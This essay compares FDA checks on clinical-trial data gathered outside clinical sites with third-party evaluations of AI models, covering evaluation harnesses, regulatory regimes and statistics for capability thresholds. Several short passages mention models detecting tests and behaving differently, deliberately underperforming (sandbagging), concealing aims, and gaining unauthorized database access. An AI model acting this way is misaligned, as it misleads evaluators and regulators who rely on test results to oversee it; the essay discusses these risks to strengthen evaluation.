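# FDA checks on trial data collected outside clinical sites, and what they imply for third-party AI evaluations

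## How regulators came to accept data from outside the clinic, and who tests AI models from outside

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug or medical device. It seldom tests the product itself. Companies run clinical trials, which are experiments with human volunteers, and FDA judges the results. Those results used to come mostly from hospitals and clinics taking part in the trial. Now some come from nurses' visits to patients' homes, distant laboratories or sensors on patients' wrists, and FDA accepts them if they pass a series of checks.

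AI developers have similarly begun to rely on outside organizations to test what their models can do and how they might cause harm, either before or after release. Somebody then has to decide how much to trust the findings. Drug regulators have made that kind of decision for decades, because nearly everything they know about a new drug comes from people they do not employ, working in places they do not control. How much of their practice applies to AI depends on the details of both activities.

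### How a conventional trial produces evidence

A trial begins with a sponsor, usually a drug company but sometimes a university or government agency. Under *Investigational New Drug Application*, the federal regulation on trials of unapproved drugs in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), the sponsor takes responsibility for the trial and starts it but does not conduct it. The sponsor writes a protocol, which sets who may take part, what they receive, what the staff measure and how statisticians will analyze the results. It must file its plans with FDA before the first volunteer takes the drug. Testing then normally goes through three phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and provides the first controlled evidence on whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves several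 hundred to several thousand people.

The investigator conducts the trial and is normally a physician at a hospital or clinic, called the site. A large trial has many sites and therefore many investigators. Each signs a form committing to follow the protocol and to personally carry out or supervise the work. The sponsor can transfer some or all of its own duties to a contract research organization, a firm that runs trials for a fee. They must put the transfer in writing, and any duty the document leaves out stays with the sponsor. FDA can act against the firm over the duties it took on, just as it could against the sponsor.

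Suppose the drug is for high blood pressure. A nurse at the site measures a participant's blood pressure at 152 over 94 and writes it in the chart. This entry is a source record, the original record of an observation, and all later datasets are derived from such records. *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of the international standard for running trials, also lists laboratory records, participants' own electronic entries and data from wearable sensors as source records. Someone at the site copies the reading into a case report form, which the investigator uses to report to the sponsor. The sponsor's data managers merge thousands of these forms, and its statisticians compare the treated group with the control group, so the reading becomes a small part of one average in a table. Meanwhile, a monitor appointed by the sponsor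 checks that the site is following the protocol and reporting accurately.

If the results look good, the sponsor sends FDA an application to market the drug. According to FDA's *Step 4*, its guide to drug review for patients, the application must contain everything from the earliest laboratory and animal work to the Phase 3 data, including any studies from abroad. FDA can refuse to review an incomplete application. The review team has 6 to 10 months for a complete one. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and a supervisor in each discipline checks their work. According to FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, the medical officer also evaluates the investigators who supplied the clinical data. A senior official makes the final decision.

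While the team reads, FDA inspectors travel to trial sites and look for signs that someone fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. Unlike monitoring, the regulator conducts inspections itself, and it has legal authority to see, copy and verify the records. In the blood pressure trial, an inspector could ask for the participant's chart and check whether it shows 152 over 94.

FDA reviewers don't meet trial participants. To judge whether a blood pressure reading is reliable, they depend on the people who handled it, most of whom the sponsor chose and paid, and on FDA's power to inspect those people's work. This was already true when every reading came from a hospital, which is why taking readings in participants' homes was a smaller legal step than it may seem.

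### How collection moved outward

Clinical trials have long drawn blood in one place and analyzed it in a laboratory somewhere else. FDA's guidance *Conducting Clinical Trials With Decentralized Elements* (2024), the basis for much current practice, gives this off-site laboratory work as its example of remote activity that many trials already include.

Trial sites then spread abroad. Citing a federal study, Henry (2010) reported in *Foreign clinical trials need stricter controls, HHS study says* that in fiscal 2008 more than half of the participants and sites in trials of drugs and biologics were outside the United States, and 80% of the marketing applications that FDA approved contained foreign trial data. The study proposed, among other things, requiring standardized electronic data. Reliance on foreign participants remained heavy. CenterWatch's *Two-Thirds of Trial Subjects for Drug Approvals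 Are Outside the U.S.* reports that, by FDA's count, 102,596 of the 292,766 participants in trials for approvals from 2015 to 2019 were in the United States. The rest came from many countries, with Poland, Germany and Russia each supplying only about 4% of the total.

FDA will accept a well-designed foreign study as support for an application even if the study ran entirely outside the agency's own filing procedure. The eCFR text sets two conditions. The people who ran the study must have followed good clinical practice, the professional standard for designing, conducting, recording and reporting trials, and FDA must be able to validate the data through an on-site inspection if it thinks one is necessary. Neither condition depends on the country where the study took place. Almost every later rule about data from unusual places also addresses how people did the work and whether FDA can inspect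 it.

Trials at foreign hospitals still took place at clinical sites, but the COVID-19 pandemic pushed many trials out of the clinic. As an emergency measure, FDA advised sponsors in March 2020 to consider phone calls, video visits and local laboratories where participants could not safely come to the site. Congress put remote methods on a permanent footing in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which directed FDA to issue final guidance to clarify and advance their use in drug and device trials. FDA published a draft in May 2023 and the final version in September 2024.

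The guidance covers decentralized elements, which are trial activities that take place away from the traditional site, such as video calls with the investigator's staff, home visits by a trial nurse, or examinations by the participant's local doctor. FDA expects these arrangements to help people with rare diseases or limited mobility take part, and to make participants more like the patients who will eventually use the product. A trial can be fully remote if the product has a well-understood safety profile and needs no complicated preparation or medical assessment. Otherwise, a mixture is more likely, with the participant receiving the drug in a hospital, for example, and doing some of the follow-up at home.

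FDA's legal requirements are the same for trials with and without decentralized elements. If a visiting nurse takes a participant's blood pressure at home, the investigator still has to keep accurate records of the reading, and an inspector may still ask to see them. Applying the same requirements does not imply that home measurements are as good as clinic measurements. FDA warns that tests participants perform alone at home may vary more.

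FDA guidance does not bind the agency or the public. FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and a sponsor may choose another method that satisfies the law. When it uses "must", it is normally restating a regulation that already applies.

### The international standard and its second annex

The other main document comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry bodies agree on common technical guidelines so that regulators in one region can accept trials from another. Its guideline on good clinical practice, E6, dates from 1996. The third revision, E6(R3), has a set of principles, Annex 1 on trials in general, and Annex 2 on newer designs and data sources. ICH adopted the principles and Annex 1 on 6 January 2025. It adopted Annex 2 on 3 June 2026, without major changes from the November 2024 draft (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces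 progress on other guidelines*).

EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice – Annex 2* (2026) is broader than FDA's guidance. Besides decentralized elements, it covers pragmatic elements, which are parts of a trial that follow ordinary medical care, and real-world data, which are health data collected outside a trial, such as medical records, insurance claims and disease registries. It also separates data that staff gather for the trial from data that the trial reuses. For example, a nurse might take a reading at a patient's home because the protocol calls for it, or the trial might reuse a reading that a family doctor took last year. The doctor's reading is harder to vouch for because the doctor didn't know about the trial and had no instructions to follow. Annex 2 includes a disclaimer that ICH does not endorse any of these methods.

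Annex 2 takes effect in the European Union on 15 January 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Canada has applied it since 4 November 2026. FDA has not adopted it, although it issued the principles and Annex 1 as final guidance in September 2025 (FDA, 2025). Its version of Annex 2 is still a draft, *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (FDA, 2024), labeled "Not for implementation." Clinical Leader's *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data*, a trade column of 3 December 2026, noted that the agency had not yet announced a date.

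FDA belongs to the council that adopted Annex 2, so it will probably adopt it too. For now, an American sponsor works under the federal regulations, the 2024 guidance and the first two parts of E6(R3), and can treat Annex 2 as a good guide to what regulators elsewhere will ask for.

### How an AI evaluation works

An AI evaluation tests what a model does under set conditions. The steps below follow *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, described its methods. The institute wrote it before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, so its timings date from that period.

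Evaluators start from a possible harm, such as a model helping a criminal break into a company's network. They work out which abilities the harm would require and write tasks that test those abilities. In a common format called "capture the flag", they hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find a way in and retrieve it.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, the evaluators place it in a harness, which the institute calls scaffolding, made up of prompts, tools, memory and control code. The harness passes the model's commands to the target computer, returns the output and prompts the model for its next step. This repeats until the model finds the flag or reaches its step limit. The institute built Inspect, a free software package that it and others use to write and run such tests.

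While the test runs, the software saves a transcript, the full step-by-step record of what the model received, wrote and did. Scoring the result afterwards is easy if the model had to find a hidden flag, because a program can check whether it submitted the right text. Open-ended answers are harder to score. Human experts can grade them, or another language model can grade them using a marking guide that experts wrote. When a model does the grading, the institute calibrates it against human experts' scores.

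A model might find the flag in 31 of 50 challenges. That figure means little alone, so evaluators compare it with a baseline, such as the performance of human specialists, novices or earlier models. They also need to report how much effort they put into elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest performance a model is capable of. Elicitation can change a score a great deal, and a low score after little effort is very weak evidence about what a determined user could achieve. Evaluators put all of this in a report for the developer and perhaps for a government or the public.

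Other evaluations depend more on people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, usually attempting each scenario only once. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools, such as an internet search. An uplift study closely resembles a clinical trial. It has human participants and a comparison group, and it is expensive.

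The AI Security Institute arranged these methods in tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results were worrying, the institute did one or two weeks of manual work, followed if necessary by several weeks of red teaming and uplift studies. By comparison, FDA's reviewers spend 6 to 10 months on an application after the trials are over.

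### Who runs them from outside

A third-party evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's evidence about it. Four are mentioned most often. The UK's AI Security Institute began testing in November 2023 and examines models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center set up joint testing with the British institute under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks an AI agent can complete on its own, and it also reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks for deception, where a model conceals what it is doing or pursues an aim nobody gave it.

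Government bodies can draw on national security expertise that a nonprofit lacks, which gives them an advantage in some subjects. None of the four does what FDA does. The British institute wrote that the science was not yet mature enough for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe, and described its own results as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

### Which parts correspond

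The table pairs the main roles and objects of a trial with their nearest equivalents in an AI evaluation.

| In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor: starts the trial and answers to FDA for it | Developer: builds the model and decides whether to release it | A sponsor cannot sell a new drug until FDA approves it |
| Investigator: conducts the trial at a site | Third-party evaluator: tests the model | An investigator is one named person, an evaluator is an organization |
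| Contract research organization: takes over a sponsor's duties in writing | Contractor: writes tasks, runs tests or grades answers | A contractor's duties depend on the particular contract |
| Protocol | Test plan: tasks, harness settings and scoring rules | Evaluators often adjust the harness as they learn what the model can do |
| Measuring device: a cuff or a wearable sensor | Harness | A cuff only takes a reading, while a harness adds to what the model can do |
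| Source record: a chart, laboratory record or sensor file | Transcript | A nurse decides what to write in a chart, while software saves a transcript automatically |
| FDA reviewers and inspectors | Whoever relies on the report: the developer, a government or a customer | FDA can demand the original records by law |

The comparison between a harness and a blood pressure cuff is the weakest of these pairings. A cuff is supposed to measure blood pressure without changing it. A harness may give the model internet access, or query it many times and process the answers, so the same model can get quite different scores in two harnesses without either score being wrong. A breathing test is a better medical comparison, because its result depends on how hard the patient blows and on whether someone is there to urge the patient on.

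Trial investigators are less independent than outside AI evaluators are meant to be. The AI Security Institute gives freedom from conflicts of interest as a main reason for using outside evaluators, whereas a trial's sponsor selects the investigator and commonly pays for the work. FDA accepts this arrangement, but it has sponsors collect details of investigators' financial interests, holds named people responsible and reserves the right to inspect. The agency can therefore offer little guidance on finding a perfectly independent tester, but it has a great deal of experience in making evidence from interested parties possible to check.

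Two other differences affect nearly every check. A sponsor can seldom afford to run a large trial twice, while an evaluator can often rerun an AI test within days. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

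## Deciding what the evidence has to support

A drug reviewer judges whether data are suitable for a stated use. For example, a registry of blood pressure readings from family doctors may be good enough for a sponsor to estimate how many patients in a region could join a trial, but far too patchy to show that a new drug lowers blood pressure by five points. The reviewer therefore has to know what the sponsor wants to prove before looking at who took the readings and how.

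Regulators call data "fit for purpose" when the data suit their intended use. In EMA's text of Annex 2, this means the data are both relevant and reliable. Relevant data contain the key items needed to answer the trial's specific question with its method, including exposure (which treatment the patient received), outcomes, and covariates (other facts about the patient, such as age, that could affect the outcome). Reliability covers accuracy, completeness, provenance (where the data came from) and traceability (whether someone can follow the data back to the original record). These definitions apply to real-world data, though some of the same considerations may also apply to data that trial staff collect remotely.

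Data can pass one half of the test and fail the other. A doctor may measure blood pressure accurately but not record whether the patient had started the drug, so the reading can't answer the trial's question. A wrist sensor may record what the protocol calls for but miss two weeks of data because its battery ran out. Routine records may also contain a disproportionate number of readings from bad days, because patients tend to see a doctor when they feel ill.

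### How strictly to check

Under section 3.4.1 of Annex 2, the depth of checking is based on criticality, or how much the decision depends on the data. Criticality is low for exploratory endpoints, which are outcomes that a sponsor measures mainly to get ideas for later research. For these, the sponsor may need to examine only the systems and processes behind the data, such as how a hospital codes diagnoses. The sponsor still has to describe the data's limitations in the trial documents and explain why this lighter check is enough.

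Key endpoints on effectiveness and safety are among the data that need the most checking. Suppose a trial of a blood pressure drug counts strokes by searching hospital databases. Even if the database is good, the sponsor may have to see the source records to confirm that a particular patient had a stroke and that a doctor assessed and recorded it. If the hospital won't allow this, the sponsor should consult the FDA.

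How much checking the data needs depends on the consequences of an error, so even an excellent registry may need record-by-record checks if it is the basis for a drug's approval.

An AI evaluator can use the same scale. Exposure corresponds to the exact model version, whether its safeguards are on, the harness, and the time and money spent on each attempt. The outcome is whether the model completed the task. Covariates include the task's difficulty and how long a human expert would need. A multiple-choice biology exam can produce accurate scores that are nearly irrelevant to whether a model helps a novice grow a virus. Checking the testing software may be enough for a score that goes into a chart of progress over the years, but if a company will release a model because of the score, someone should be able to read the transcripts.

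Before they run anything, evaluators should therefore write down who will make the decision, which model it concerns, what threshold applies, and what happens if the answer is wrong. Otherwise they may choose the threshold after seeing the score.

### The decisions an AI evaluation could support

FDA reviewers know their question in advance because the law requires them to decide whether a drug is safe and effective for the use on its label. AI evaluators face several possible decisions, most of which do not work like drug approval.

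| Decision | Who decides | What the evidence has to address | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review under Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency director designates models; several agencies review them | Whether cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Not under the order, though the government has used other powers |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer first, then the European Commission | Whether severe risks are acceptable under the developer's own framework | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
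| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer; the states enforce disclosure and other duties | Whether the developer's safety claims and practices match its published framework | No approval step |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Licensed verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, and whether such a risk is imminent | Yes, by temporary emergency order |
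| A developer's own thresholds | Company leadership | Whether the model needs stronger safeguards | Yes, by the company's own choice |

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers volunteer their most capable models for government review for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

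The administration had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had access to it. People briefed on White House meetings about the framework told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves. Axios also reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

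This makes fitness for purpose very hard to judge from outside. A third-party evaluator can measure a model's hacking ability carefully and still not know whether the result is relevant to a classified threshold. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some evaluators may learn more than others.

The review may not really be voluntary. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is a license in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, makes much the same argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its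 GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

The events of June show that the government can stop a release, but they don't quite establish a licensing system. Export controls are a separate legal power, and OpenAI complied with a request. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, compulsory licensing would need a basis in statute, which the order does not invoke, and courts would quickly block it without one. That may not help a developer much in practice, because a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's lead over its competitors, and a company that expects export controls if it refuses has a strong reason to agree. Developers should probably treat the government's view as decisive for the models it cares about, even though the order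 gives it no formal veto.

The White House also announced an accord with leading AI companies on 29 September. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. The auditor's evidence would be about the company's controls, and a model could be dangerous even if the company followed all of them, for instance if they covered the wrong risks.

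#### Europe and the states

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework, sets its own acceptable risk levels and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must also use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission does not approve models before sale. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets it ask for information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. An outside test could therefore support both the developer's decision before release and the Commission's decision afterwards. The Commission may well need a different kind of evidence from the developer.

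California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, a report that includes their risk assessments and the role of any third-party evaluators. The state can seek civil penalties for violations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. The approach also aims to produce evidence for later laws, much as drug regulators learned from applications. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028 and setting rules on who may perform them.

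An evaluator working under these state laws mostly has to help determine whether a company did what it promised, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. A company can pass more easily if its framework is vague.

#### Congress and the developers

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected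 benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable, material risk of a model contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving weapons, certain unsupervised crimes or loss of control.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could suspend development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and could renew the suspension only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including auditing.

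*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill, reported by Reuters, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework that would give the federal government a role in AI testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

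For now, the developer's own policy is often the most direct link between a test result and a release decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a model that reached a "High" level of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before release. Company leaders made the decision after an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence. OpenAI can revise the policy, and that version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. An evaluator should therefore record which version of a threshold the test was designed to address.

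### Should AI models need approval before release, like drugs?

Under the American laws and proposals above, a company can generally release a model unless someone has grounds to stop it. Drug companies, by contrast, must persuade FDA to approve a new drug before they can sell it. Several researchers have considered whether AI should move to a similar approval system.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation, in which the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation as a condition of a license. They thought a simple copy of this system would fit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can yet list all the possible harms or estimate their probability. Harm can also spread beyond the person using the model, and different companies may build, adapt and deploy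 it. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, was more favorable. In *Safe before sale* (2023), it recommended requiring approval for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) before they reach the market, with the developer carrying the burden of proof. It also wanted regulators to examine safety evidence directly and continue checking after release. The AI Now Institute, a New York policy group, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA's control over market access gives companies a powerful reason to produce information they might otherwise never collect.

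The last argument is persuasive for drugs, because a sponsor would be unlikely to spend years on a Phase 3 trial if it could sell the drug without one. But AI developers already run many evaluations voluntarily, so a requirement would be useful mainly for tests that might delay a release, and for access and disclosure that developers would prefer to avoid.

Opponents doubt that a company should need government permission to release a model. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that industry standards should develop through experience and that licensing is more likely to become a barrier that protects large incumbents. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about political leverage, because a company that needs the government's permission to earn revenue may agree to conditions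 on the content of its model's answers.

Recent events give some support to the fear of political leverage. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes American developers as exposed to sudden suspensions under criteria the public has never seen. But this is largely an objection to hidden criteria and unchecked discretion, which a law could address by publishing the standard and letting companies challenge a refusal in court, as drug law does. Conner wants much the same for AI, including judicial review of any order to restrict a model. Licensing could still attract political pressure, and an American law would probably face First Amendment challenges, but published criteria would at least make improper conditions easier to spot.

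The worry about incumbents depends on who has to comply. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would apply only to the largest developers, so a start-up would not have to hire a verifier. Secret rules could still hurt smaller firms. Axios reported that companies the White House did not invite to its briefings remained uninformed about the framework.

Learning from experience, as AEI prefers, works best when mistakes are frequent and small, as when car makers improve brakes after studying many crashes. It is a poor plan for an event that kills thousands of people, since the first case might be the one that regulation was supposed to prevent. But without past cases, it is also hard for advocates of approval to show that a test predicts the event.

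They also assume that release is the right moment to check. A pill can't harm the public while it sits in a warehouse, but an AI agent can cause harm during a test or while the developer's own staff use it. According to Singer and colleagues, models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. The FRONTIER Act therefore covers internal use, which a check at release would miss.

It is easier to define the product being regulated when a rule is narrow. FDA approves a drug for particular uses and doses, although doctors may prescribe it for others. A regulator could similarly ask whether one version of a model, with specified safeguards, gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon, but it could not sensibly ask whether a general-purpose model is "safe" for every use. Even the narrow question would come up again whenever the developer changed the model, and the FRONTIER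 Act leaves a new Commerce Department official to define "substantial modification".

It also matters whether a bad decision can be reversed. The government could remove Fable from public access because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and nobody can recall every copy. Approval before release would therefore be most useful for open models, which the White House framework leaves out.

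Time may be the hardest constraint. The executive order allows a review of up to 30 days, while FDA spends months reviewing an application, after trials that take years. A month is enough for automated tests and some expert work, but a large study with human volunteers would have to start before the review begins.

Drug approval also took time to reach its present form. Under the 1938 drug law, companies had to submit evidence of safety, and a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1962, Congress also required companies to prove effectiveness. The 1938 system somewhat resembles the 30-day AI review, except that it was compulsory. These arguments support a narrow, public and reviewable check for a few severe harms rather than a general license for AI models. The check could become stricter as the tests improve.

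### Why "it cannot" needs more evidence than "it can"

The legal arrangement affects which claim the evidence has to support. A Secretary of Commerce who wants to suspend a model needs evidence that it can cause a catastrophe, while a developer seeking approval would need evidence that the model can't, or that its safeguards would prevent one.

One genuine success can show that a model is able to do something. If it breaks into a test network, the evaluators can read the transcript, check that it didn't find a leaked answer, and repeat the attempt. A failure is much less informative. The model may lack the ability, but it's also possible that the harness had a broken tool, the evaluators stopped too early, or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Those last three would make the score understate what the model can do, and a criminal who gets the model after release may find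 a better method than the evaluators did.

If none of the 3,000 participants in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on a rate at roughly 3/*n* when no events occur in *n* independent trials. Likewise, if a model fails at an attack in all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%. An attacker with that success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

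More attempts reduce this uncertainty, but they don't fix a broken harness. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they try to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because a badly run trial can make two drugs look alike by failing to detect a difference between them. The researchers therefore need reason to believe that the trial would have detected a difference, an ability called assay sensitivity. An AI evaluator can run the same tasks with a model or human expert known to have the skill. If that model or expert also fails, the new model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

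A test can almost never support the claim that a model cannot do something. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the model did not do it in the evaluator's harness, with a stated amount of effort, but whoever relies on the report then has to judge how much better a real attacker might do.

### An example: 12 successes in 100 tasks

Suppose a developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if a model can complete at least 20% of a certain class of network intrusion tasks. A third-party evaluator runs a new model once on each of 100 such tasks, and the model completes 12. The evaluator reports that the model is below the threshold, and the developer plans to release it without the extra safeguards.

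The observed rate is 12%, but another set of 100 similar tasks might have produced 9 successes or 16. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it works better than the simplest textbook formula when the rate is low. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

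center = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 successes in 100 tasks, the center is 13.4% and the half-width is 6.4 percentage points. The interval runs from about 7.0% to 19.8%, so its upper end is just below 20%. With 13 successes, the upper end would be about 21.0%.

The calculation assumes that the 100 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, that their results are independent, and that the scores are correct. It also takes the harness and the model's behavior as given, so the interval does not account for the possibility that a better harness would have doubled the score.

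The 12% result is the main reason for releasing the model without extra safeguards, and an error on a single task could change the conclusion. That puts the result at the top of the criticality scale, where, under Annex 2, a sponsor would go back to the source records. An error of one or two tasks would hardly matter if the result were exploratory, as it would be in a research paper comparing several generations of models. At best, the test supports the claim that this model, in this harness and with this much effort, completes fewer than 20% of tasks like these, but the developer's decision depends on what attackers will be able to do with the model after release.

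## Checking who collected the data

The 12% result on those 100 intrusion tasks depends on how well people built the harness and decided which attempts counted as successes, just as a blood pressure reading depends on the person using the cuff. FDA sorts people who handle trial data by the tasks they do, and doesn't expect them all to have the same qualifications.

### Sorting collectors by task

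In its 2024 guidance, FDA lets an investigator hand some trial work to local health care providers, such as a participant's own doctor. The work has to be something they already do in ordinary practice, such as taking blood pressure, and it shouldn't require detailed knowledge of the protocol or the drug. The investigator passes on any special instructions, such as having the participant rest for five minutes before a reading, and regularly reviews the results. FDA does not count these providers as trial personnel.

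Trained trial personnel do the work unique to the study. If they contribute directly and significantly to the data, or need detailed knowledge of the protocol, the investigator names them as subinvestigators on Form FDA 1572, the statement that every investigator in such a drug trial completes. FDA's examples of such work include assessing adverse events (medical problems during the trial) and applying a scoring system from the protocol. FDA also considers local providers unsuitable for obtaining informed consent, because participants may ask questions that only someone who knows the trial can answer.

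The guidance divides laboratory work in much the same way. Local laboratories can generally run routine, well-standardized tests, while a designated laboratory should handle anything specialized or specific to the trial. A visiting nurse can still draw blood at the participant's home and send it to the designated laboratory.

| Task in the blood pressure trial | Who can do it | Where FDA finds the name | Similar work in an AI evaluation |
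|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a routine reading | Local doctor or nurse | Report of the visit | Running a fixed test that a program scores |
| Rating disability after a stroke on the protocol's scale | Trained trial personnel | Form 1572, as a subinvestigator | Adjusting the harness or grading open-ended answers |
| Measuring an experimental marker in the blood | Designated laboratory | Form 1572, as a laboratory | Trying out a model's biological instructions in a real laboratory |

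This sorting doesn't depend on how critical the data are to the trial. Blood pressure is the trial's main result, yet local nurses who aren't listed on any FDA form could take many of the readings. That is reasonable because taking a reading leaves little room for judgment. It would be a bad way to collect disability ratings, because two careful doctors might rate the same patient differently.

An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule and name the people who tuned the harness and graded the answers, because their choices can change the score. If a language model did the grading, a named person should compare its grades with those given by people and take responsibility for the result.

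#### Why FDA dropped the log of local providers

FDA's 2023 draft guidance called for investigators to keep a log of the local providers who performed trial tasks. Clinical trial experts said the draft's reporting requirements were unclear, and industry groups asked why it seemed to hold decentralized trials to a higher standard than conventional ones. In *FDA's final guidance on DCTs adds clarity on HCP task log*, Craven (2024) reported that FDA removed every mention of the log when it addressed the comments.

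The final guidance states that investigators don't need a log, but each report from a local provider should include the provider's name and the date of the work. The log would mostly have duplicated that information. It would have made some patterns easier to see, such as one nurse recording a blood pressure of 130 over 80 for 40 different participants, but a sponsor with electronic records can search for those patterns without a log.

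#### Contractors and financial interests

The sponsor must make sure that any network of local clinics or pharmacies it hires is qualified for the work. It should also keep a record of these networks and its other contractors, including each one's role. An investigator should enroll only as many participants as they can properly supervise, which is a useful limit when staff are spread over several states.

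A separate federal regulation, 21 CFR part 54, requires a company applying to market a drug or device to disclose certain financial interests of the investigators and subinvestigators in its key studies, or certify that they have none. These interests include pay that depends on the study's outcome, a patent or other proprietary interest in the product, more than $50,000 of stock in a publicly traded sponsor, any ownership stake in a sponsor whose shares have no public price, and more than $25,000 in other payments, such as consulting fees. The ordinary cost of running the study doesn't count. An interest doesn't automatically disqualify the data, since FDA also considers whether the study's design limits bias, for instance by keeping investigators from knowing who received the drug.

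### When outside laboratories made up the data

Many medical devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The application often includes results from biocompatibility tests, which check whether a device's materials kill cells, irritate skin or poison the body. Manufacturers commonly hire outside laboratories to run these tests on cell cultures and animals.

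On 20 February 2024, FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* warned manufacturers that a growing number of the laboratories they hired, including many in China and India, were submitting data they had fabricated or copied from other applications. FDA reminded manufacturers that they had to qualify these laboratories and check the results themselves.

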